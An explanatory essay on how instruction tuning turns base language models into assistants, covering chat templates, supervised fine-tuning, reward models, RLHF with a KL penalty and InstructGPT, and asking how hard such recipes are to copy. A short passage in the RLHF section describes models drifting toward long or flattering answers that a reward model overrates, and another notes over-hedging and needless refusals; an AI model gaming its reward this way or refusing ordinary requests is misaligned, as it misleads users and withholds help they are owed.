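# Instruction-tuned language models: what the training changes and how hard it is to copy

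## Base models, instruct models and what it means to copy one

An instruct model is a language model trained to carry out requests. ChatGPT and Claude run on instruct models. Each starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict how text continues, so it may answer a question with another question. A second round of training turns the base model into an assistant. This round is much shorter than the first in the cases that developers have documented. It is not yet known whether a rival would find the second round harder to reproduce than the first.

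### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. OpenAI, for example, gave its open-weight gpt-oss models a vocabulary of 201,088. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply comes out one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

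$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns high probability to real text. This text comes from the web, books and code. According to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, pretraining often uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens, and laboratories collect and filter 10 to 20 times more than they use.

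A base model's training objective does not distinguish requests from other text. Questions on web pages often appear in quizzes or worksheets, where the most likely next text is another question. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, while an instruct model replies that the capital of France is Paris.

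OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) compares how GPT-3, a base model, and InstructGPT responded to the same prompt (the text given to a model), which asked them to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 wrote more requests like it, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began its answer with "People went to the moon". The two models share an architecture, and according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) they differ only in InstructGPT's further training on human data. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained GPT-3's behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

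The base model often still produces the right answer. When Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to say who governed Florida and who represented Arizona in the Senate. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model built on the same base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) offers a way to make this precise. Take a request, a good response to it, and a good response to some unrelated request. A model has what the paper calls the response-ranking capability if

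$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{request}) > p(\text{response}' \mid \text{request}),$$

where response′ is the unrelated one. Both probabilities can be tiny. A model can therefore rank the right answer above the wrong one and still never write it, because a third kind of text, such as another question, is likelier than either. For a model in that position, training has to make answers in general more likely, and the matching of answer to request is already there.

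### The chat template

Like base models, instruct models continue text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, calls this the critical insight for understanding them. Instruct models differ from base models in their training and in the text they are given. Software wraps that text in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show which text is the user's and which is the model's.

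Take the question about France again. A base model receives a token that marks the start of a text, then the question, then nothing. An instruct model receives a longer sequence. In the common format that RLHF Book sets out, it runs as follows:

- the token that marks the start of the text;
- a marker that opens a message, the word "user" and a line break;
- the question itself;
- a marker that closes the message, and a line break;
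- the opening marker again, the word "assistant" and a line break.

The input ends with the header that introduces the assistant's reply. In the model's training data, a helpful reply always followed that header, so a helpful reply is the most likely continuation. The model writes that the capital of France is Paris, then produces the closing marker, and the software stops it there. A developer can put a "system" message before the user's, containing today's date or an instruction to talk like a pirate. A follow-up question extends the same sequence.

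Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves out the final header, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Developers also use this tendency to set the format of a reply. They write its first few characters, such as the opening of a data file, and the model completes it in that format.

The chat markers are pure convention. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and each performs far worse with the wrong set. The markers may mean nothing to a base model. Llama 3's extra markers are untrained in its base version, according to the documentation for the PyTorch software library. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the small Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. A base model can still answer questions well with no change to its parameters. As the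 machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, a question-and-answer prefix or a few worked examples gives the model a pattern in the prompt to continue.

Some recent base models can answer questions without a chat template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered better inside a template, while Qwen2.5 base models did best without one, answering 100% of the questions, though not necessarily correctly. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the Qwen models' behavior to the large amount of synthetic data in their pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that more and more mainstream models are trained on instruction data before post-training begins.

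So the label "base model" no longer guarantees that a model wasn't trained on requests. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers test base models, accepts this and instead distinguishes pretraining from post-training by how developers choose the data. They don't deliberately exclude wrong answers and bad reasoning from pretraining text, but they pick post-training examples because they are right. That distinction seems fair for most of pretraining, though less so for its last stage, for which developers now select text carefully. This matters for copying because a rival who downloads a recent open base model may also get part of somebody's instruct training.

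### From pretraining to a finished assistant

Few developers publish every step of training. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, did so for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. The stages below are those the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes for the 32-billion-parameter version.

- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token on general text, here 5.5 trillion tokens of it.
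- Midtraining continues the same prediction on 100 billion tokens of selected text, heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers.
- Long-context extension adds another 100 billion tokens, many from long documents, so that the model can handle about 65,000 tokens at once.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example requests paired with the responses it should give.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse responses.
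- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own responses, checks them with a program where the task allows it, as in mathematics or code, and makes the successful ones more likely.

The first three stages produce the base model. Everything after them is post-training, which shapes how the model responds. "Instruct training" is the part of post-training that teaches the model to carry out requests.

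Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an older method with the same goal. Developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting version. DPO trains the model on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

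The largest open models now go through more complex post-training. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and merged them into one model by on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. A model's recipe is the full set of its post-training data, stages, settings and tests, in order.

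Post-training takes much less machine time than pretraining, but that measure understates the work of developing a recipe. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with less than 2% of the computing power and data used to pretrain GPT-3. Olmo 3 Think 32B, a variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Producing the base model took 47 of those days and post-training took nine. Ettinger and colleagues spent the nine days differently from the 47, running stages several times, with four candidate learning rates for SFT alone, because theory gives little guidance on the right settings. The 56 days also exclude the team's earlier work developing the recipe on smaller models.

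### The claim, and three things to copy

The claim being tested is that the recipe behind a good instruct model is harder to reproduce than the size of the pretrained model beneath it. John Schulman, who led post-training at OpenAI, made a milder claim in May 2024. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how much of a moat, or lasting advantage over competitors, better post-training would be. Schulman called it "something of a moat" because the work is complex and takes skilled people and a good deal of tacit knowledge. He did not say that it was a bigger obstacle than scale, and he added that the companies with the most serious pretraining also had the most serious post-training. He expected that smaller firms could clone another model's outputs, which he said "catches you up to a large extent."

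How much a recipe improves a model doesn't show how hard the recipe is to copy. The improvement can be large. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* recounts how the OLMoE team, also at the Allen Institute, raised its instruct model's average score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining alone. But a valuable recipe may be easy to copy once somebody has published it, or once the resulting model is on sale and anyone can collect its answers.

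The answer also depends on what the rival is after, and there are three quite different targets.

One target is basic instruction following, where the model answers a request instead of continuing it. *Becoming self-instruct* (2023) measures this as the ratio of "answer-like" to "continuation-like" responses. The measure excludes response quality by design, so a model could score perfectly and still get every fact wrong. If base models already rank the right response above an unrelated one, this target should be easy to reach.

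Matching the overall quality of a given product is harder, but the target is fixed. A rival can spend a year trying to match ChatGPT as it was on a certain date, for example, using test scores and users' preferences to compare the two. Success doesn't necessarily show that the rival has reproduced the product's training recipe, because by then it probably also has a better base model, which may explain the result.

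Another target is the skills and character of the strongest current models, including how they manage long tasks, what they refuse and how they talk. This target keeps changing while the rival tries to copy it. *DeepSeek-V4* places its model about three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests, just short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek built its own base model and did its own post-training, so the gap alone does not show which of the two was lagging. The claim could well be false for the first target and true for this one.

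### What counts as scale

"Pretraining scale" covers the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the computing power needed to train the model on those tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives a total of roughly 10²⁵ operations. These figures are public in the technical report, but most organisations don't have enough chips or money to train a model at that scale.

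The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over twelve-month periods. A company that learns from the leader what works should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax's share of 23% fits that pattern but Z.ai's 12% does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

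The cost of training a large base model can also fall. In September 2026 the American start-up Magic, which said it did not yet have 100,000 chips, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for around $0.5 million. It also reported that a run costing about $4 million beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. If others can do the same, the chips and money needed to train a large base model will be less of a barrier to copying one. But some of what looks like an advantage of scale also comes from know-how. Magic used a better pretraining method that it had developed over a long period, and a rival without that method would still pay close to the old price.

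## Supervised fine-tuning on requests and responses

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text, which now consists of requests and responses wrapped in the chat template.

### The loss

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the response, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower it. Write $x$ for the request and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the tokens of the response. For one example, the loss is

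$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose the request is "What is the capital of France?", the response is the single token "Paris", and the base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1 because another quiz question is a more likely continuation. The loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

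The corrections shrink during training. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for "Paris" is $p-1$, so the correction to that score is nine times smaller at the end than at the start. Training on a token that the base model already expects therefore changes the model very little. In practice the response also ends with a closing marker, which usually counts towards the loss like any other token, so the model learns to stop.

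The formula includes the request only as text the model has read, and training doesn't score the model on predicting it. This is called masking. In use, the software supplies the request and the model writes only the reply, so learning to imitate users' questions seems like wasted effort.

Masking isn't always the best choice, though. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) scored the request tokens as well. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two answers to a request is better. With one training set of long requests and short answers, scoring the requests raised the win rate of Llama-2-7B, a small base model from Meta, from 4.4% to 9.8% against an older OpenAI model. With LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples, the win rate stayed at 33%. They argue that a model with few response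 tokens to learn from soon memorises them, and that having to predict the requests too limits this.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave request tokens and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. They trained 525 models, trying 35 pairs of weights on each of 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The usual setting, 0 for requests and 1 for responses, never had the best average score over five benchmarks. The best setting for each combination beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. That gain is probably partly luck, because they picked the best of 35 runs after seeing the benchmark scores. The gains ranged from under 1% to 20%, and the best weights differed from case to case, so a developer who wants the gain has to find the right weights by trial and error.

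### Where the examples came from

Researchers built the first large training sets from existing academic datasets for tasks such as translation and summarising, using templates to turn each item into a request in plain English. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this with more than 60 datasets and trained a 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, on them. They tested it on types of task that the training had left out. Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. FLAN's performance depended on the number of training datasets, the size of the model and the use of natural-language instructions.

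A second model from the same period, T0, often outperformed models many times its size. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) attributes this to training on many datasets with many differently worded prompts. So on these tasks, good training examples could make up for a much smaller model size. T0 was easy to copy because its team released the prompts along with the models. Task collections then grew quickly, and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) puts a later version of the FLAN data at over a million question-answer pairs.

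However, people ask chatbots for much more than academic tasks. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write the responses it wanted. The software company Databricks published Dolly, a set of 15,011 human-written examples, including brainstorming and creative writing. Such data is slow to produce. *Self-Instruct* (2022) points out that writers need creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them.

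Its solution was to have a pretrained model write the examples. The process starts from 175 handwritten tasks, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). The model reads some of these tasks and writes new ones, then writes inputs and answers for them. Software discards poor or repetitive tasks and adds the rest to the pool, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the developers fine-tune the model on the pool. A base model tends to continue a list of requests with more requests, which is unhelpful in an assistant but useful for generating new tasks.

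In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took human-written web pages as the responses and had a model write the request that each page would answer. The model also selected the best pairs for the next round of training. After two rounds, their version of Llama ranked above every other Llama-based model that hadn't learned from a stronger model's outputs on a public leaderboard.

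Answers written by models, usually stronger than the one being trained, have since replaced human demonstrations in much of the training data. GPT4-Alpaca, for example, has 52,002 examples with answers from GPT-4. Some newer sets also include long written-out reasoning, which is thought to be rare in pretraining text. DeepSeek-V4's last stage, on-policy distillation, uses no written demonstrations. People still help choose the requests and decide which answers are good enough to keep.

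### Instruction following without the usual training

All these datasets pair requests with suitable answers. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, John Hewitt and colleagues at Stanford tested whether that pairing is necessary. They altered two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and compared each altered version with the same base model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on LIMA's 1,030 examples. The measure was again the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where 50% would mean equal quality.

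One experiment trained a Llama model on LIMA's responses alone, with the requests deleted, so nothing in the training showed which response belonged to which request. The model still won 43.3% of comparisons, while the base model without this training won 2.4%.

Models trained on a single task, such as writing a poem from its title or solving mathematics word problems, still mostly gave ordinary answers to ordinary requests.

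| Change to the base model | Wins, Llama-2-7B | Wins, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on responses without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not tested |

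(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poetry, but its table of results has that figure for mathematics.)

The chess-trained model was the exception, replying with a list of moves when asked how the US states got their names. The researchers suspect this is partly because chess games nearly always open in one of a few ways, which makes the first tokens of a response very predictable. The other models kept only traces of their training. The mathematics model tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did, but it fully adopted their style only when the request looked like a mathematics problem. Hewitt and colleagues warn that a company that fine-tunes a base model for one narrow job may have made a general chatbot, and should test it as one.

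The last experiment used no training at all. The researchers wrote a tiny second model by hand and multiplied its probabilities by the base model's:

$$p(w \mid \text{text}) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid \text{text})\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid \text{text})}{Z}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate for the next token and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The hand-written model gives each token a score $s$, which multiplies the token's odds against a token with no score by $e^s$. It has three rules:

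- The token that ends the text gains 15 points for every 250 tokens of response. After 50 tokens its score is 3, which makes stopping about 20 times likelier.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. "I" loses 5 points, which divides its odds by about 150, because base models often used it to start a needless refusal. Tokens for headings and lists gain 1.
- Any token already in the response loses 1.5 points, which discourages repetition.

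None of the rules depends on the meaning of the request. With all of them applied, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as models trained on poems or mathematics. Each rule mattered, and without the one on ending, the rate fell to 10.4%. The answers were coherent but often not very good, and the researchers had adjusted the scores by hand on a separate set of 56 requests.

The simplest explanation is that base models already match answers to requests. The response-ranking capability described earlier gives a direct check. Llama-2-7B preferred the right response to an unrelated one 80.4% of the time before any fine-tuning and about as often, 77.4%, after it, where guessing would give 50%. Consistent with this, Chatterjee and colleagues found that training on requests alone also improved instruction following over the base model in many of their cases, though not all.

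Some of the responses might have revealed the request by restating it. The Stanford team found 99 such responses in LIMA, rewrote them and got nearly the same win rate for OLMo. Replacing the words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template with "A" and "B" also made little difference. It is harder to rule out that the base models were pretrained on some instruction data. Nobody outside Meta can do so for Llama-2. OLMo's developers hadn't deliberately included any, and its results were similar, but ordinary web text contains plenty of questions with answers.

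Given a decent base model, this makes basic instruction following very cheap for a rival. It doesn't bring the rival close to a finished product, because the comparison was with an instruct model fine-tuned on a thousand examples. Shi and colleagues show how far such a model is from a commercial one. On their version of AlpacaEval, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on LIMA won 33% of comparisons with the older OpenAI model, while Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own assistant, won 79%. Meta had used far more data, as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The pretrained model's existing ability to match answers to questions does not explain the difference.

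### Style without knowledge

Fine-tuning on responses also teaches a model their style. Sebastian Raschka notes that if most of the examples are short, the model tends to become concise, and if they have headings, it will write headings. Facts are harder to teach this way. The loss rewards the model for reproducing the demonstrated answer, whether or not the model had any basis for it.

Suppose a training example gives the birth year of an obscure doctor whom the pretraining data never mentioned. The model can lower its loss only by naming a year that nothing in its pretraining supports. It may eventually learn that year, but it may also learn, more generally, to give a definite year whenever somebody asks for one. Researchers call such confident, made-up answers hallucinations.

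*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that agreed with what it already knew, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. A review of later work in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this training causes hallucinations in two ways. When the model can't answer a question, it imitates the responses it saw for unfamiliar facts in training. It also becomes more likely to produce names it newly learned as answers in contexts where they don't belong.

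Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) make the broadest criticism of the method in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned five base models, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on sets of about 1,000 to 326,000 examples. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. GPT-4 Turbo then rated the answers to 800 requests on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and four human experts studied the errors.

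LoRA mostly changed how sentences began, and the rest still came from what the base model had learned in pretraining. Full fine-tuning changed the whole answer and usually made it worse. The factuality scores below are for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 trained on parts of one large public dataset.

| Training examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.76 | 2.57 |
| 50,000 | 3.96 | 2.67 |
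| 326,000 | 4.05 | 3.33 |

LoRA with a thousand examples beat full fine-tuning with 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on public data does not add useful knowledge, and that giving LoRA more examples does not help significantly. The second conclusion seems too strong for this model, because its scores rise steadily with more data under both methods.

In their study of errors, the experts took 1,000 invented phrases from the answers of fully fine-tuned models and judged that 87% came from a related example in the training data. For models tuned with LoRA, the figure was 13.9% of 500 phrases. One model's answer to a question about the largest and shortest words in English combined part of an example about the longest basketball tournament with part of one about the smallest atom. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they rest on the experts' judgement, and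 the experts found the links hard to trace.

Long examples caused a related problem. Models trained on LIMA's detailed answers often began correctly, then ran out of knowledge and made things up to reach the expected length. When GPT-4 shortened the training answers, the models made up less and scored higher for factuality and helpfulness, though their answers had less depth. The right length for a demonstration depends on what the base model knows, so a rival can't assume that a borrowed dataset will suit a different base model.

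Full fine-tuning may be less harmful than these numbers suggest, because the researchers used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for both methods and every model. Chatterjee and colleagues used a rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning of Mistral-7B. In the limitations study, Mistral fully fine-tuned on 52,000 examples scored 1.2 for factuality and 1.8 for clarity, close to the lowest possible mark, against 4.3 and 4.9 with LoRA. Answers that bad seem more likely to result from overly large training steps than from a few misleading facts, so the learning rate may explain at least some of the gap between the methods.

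The study also left out DPO and RLHF, and cautions that its findings may not hold for specialised data such as step-by-step mathematics. Meta's own chat model outscored all of the study's Llama-2-7B versions, and the study couldn't determine whether this was due to RLHF or to a larger and better set of examples. Still, together with the experiments on new facts, the results point to a limit on what better demonstrations can do. A rival whose base model lacks the knowledge will have trouble adding it through supervised fine-tuning, and may end up with a model that sounds informed but is wrong more often.

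### Training on scrambled requests

If the base model already matches requests to answers, the exact wording of the requests in training might not matter much. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged the instructions in a set of 122,806 examples that combined academic tasks, the human-written Dolly set and GPT4-Alpaca. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, or removed minor words such as "the" and "of". They used LoRA to train four base models from the Llama and Qwen families on versions of the data with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions damaged.

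Damaging the instructions did little harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.1% after training on clean instructions and 78.6% after training on damaged ones. When the test prompts were damaged too, the gain was larger, from 71.4% to 72.8%. Other cases showed no benefit. The smallest Qwen model scored 74.3% on the clean test before fine-tuning and after either kind of training, and the largest did very slightly worse on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

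The researchers also shuffled all the words in each GPT4-Alpaca instruction and trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama on the result. It scored 58% on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 56% when trained on the original instructions. Scores varied by about two points between runs, so this is no real improvement, but it is surprising that scrambling the instructions didn't lower the score.

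Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the noise keeps a model from relying on particular phrasings. A simpler explanation is that they damaged only the instruction and left any accompanying text intact, so the model could often work out the task from the text and the answer. The main tests also put worked examples in the prompt, which show even a base model what to do, and they measure knowledge and reasoning much more than the ability to follow an unusual request. In one of the researchers' examples, the large Llama trained on damaged instructions could still pick the sentence with the correct order of adjectives when the question had spelling mistakes, but it chose the wrong sentence when the damage changed "correct" to "following".

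## Training on preferences and on checked answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs a good response for every request in the training set, but judging a response is often easier than writing one. Someone who can't write a decent poem may still know which of two poems is better, and a short program can check the answer to a mathematics problem that it can't solve. Reinforcement learning and DPO train models on these kinds of judgements.

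### Reward models

A reward model takes a request and a response and outputs a score for the response. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the last layer, which normally gives each possible next token a probability, with a layer that outputs one number. They train it on comparisons, each consisting of a request $x$, a response $y_w$ that somebody preferred and a response $y_l$ that they rejected.

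The comparisons contain no scores, so training needs a formula that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

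The loss is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. It is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and the corrections are largest for pairs in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten points to every score would not change the loss.

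A reward model can be no more consistent than the people it learns from. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its contractors agreed with one another on which of two answers was better about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted a contractor's choice correctly 72.4% of the time if it had trained on that contractor's comparisons, and 69.6% of the time if it had not.

A model trained on preferences also learns the habits of the people who judge its answers. InstructGPT, for example, tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. OpenAI suspects this was partly because it instructed the contractors who judged answers to reward humility about uncertain facts. They may have favoured cautious answers in general, which would have led the reward model to score caution highly.

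A more serious weakness is that the reward model's scores are reliable only for text like that in the comparisons. The next stage trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, and some of the highest may go to unusual responses that the reward model overrates.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

This stage uses a set of requests without responses. The language model, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, writes a response to each request. The reward model scores each response, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, while the reward model stays fixed.

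Write $p_0$ for the starting model's probabilities and $p$ for those of the model in training. The objective is to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own responses. The second is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from settling on a few high-scoring answers.

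This objective has an exact solution. Take a single request and leave $x$ out of the notation. Putting both terms under one sum gives

$$J = -\beta\sum_y p(y)\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $\log p_0(y)+r(y)/\beta=\log p^*(y)+\log Z$. Substituting this into the sum leaves

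$$J=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ is largest when $p=p^*$, which means each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose a request has three possible responses, A, B and C, with old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta=1$, the multipliers are $e^0=1$, $e^1=2.72$ and $e^2=7.39$. Multiplying the old probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives new probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The table shows the same calculation for three strengths of penalty.

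| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

At $\beta=1$, B is still more likely than C despite its lower reward, because it started out three times as likely. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, raising C's from about 7 to about 55 and giving C two-thirds of the probability. At $\beta=0.1$, C would have more than 99.9%. A weaker penalty therefore concentrates probability on the answer the reward model scores highest. This is fine if C is the best answer, but it makes the model worse if the reward model overrates C because it is long or flattering.

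Real training only approximates this solution. A model can't adjust each response separately, because all its responses depend on the same parameters, and it learns only from the responses it samples. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also trains a value model to predict the reward. The update then depends on whether a response did better or worse than predicted. PPO therefore requires running four networks at once: the language model, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value model. Rafailov and colleagues describe the procedure as complex and often unstable.

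The penalty also needs tuning. OpenAI got its best results with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor results at 0 and 2. According to Lambert in *Lecture 10*, the first project to use RLHF on language models instead set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ automatically during training to keep the divergence near that target.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI combined these methods in InstructGPT, and its three steps became the standard recipe for several years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the steps in detail.

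| Step | Training prompts | What contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | written responses |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | rankings of four to nine responses per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing |

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well their rankings agreed with the researchers'. The contractors wrote most of the prompts for the first step. Most of the reward model's prompts, and all of those for reinforcement learning, came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

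Rankings produce many comparisons with little work, since nine ranked responses contain 36 pairs. But when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch solved the problem. Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could also be unstable, so the researchers used one with 6 billion parameters for every size of InstructGPT.

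The contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where the response should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT invented content in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

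These results combine the effects of all three training steps. To separate them, OpenAI also compared the largest InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time. So the preference comparisons and reinforcement learning added a good deal to what the model had learned from demonstrations.

OpenAI also fine-tuned the large GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections of academic tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A small set of examples that matched customers' requests was more useful than a very large set of academic tasks. A rival without customers would have had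 to guess what those requests were, though OpenAI started with prompts its contractors had invented.

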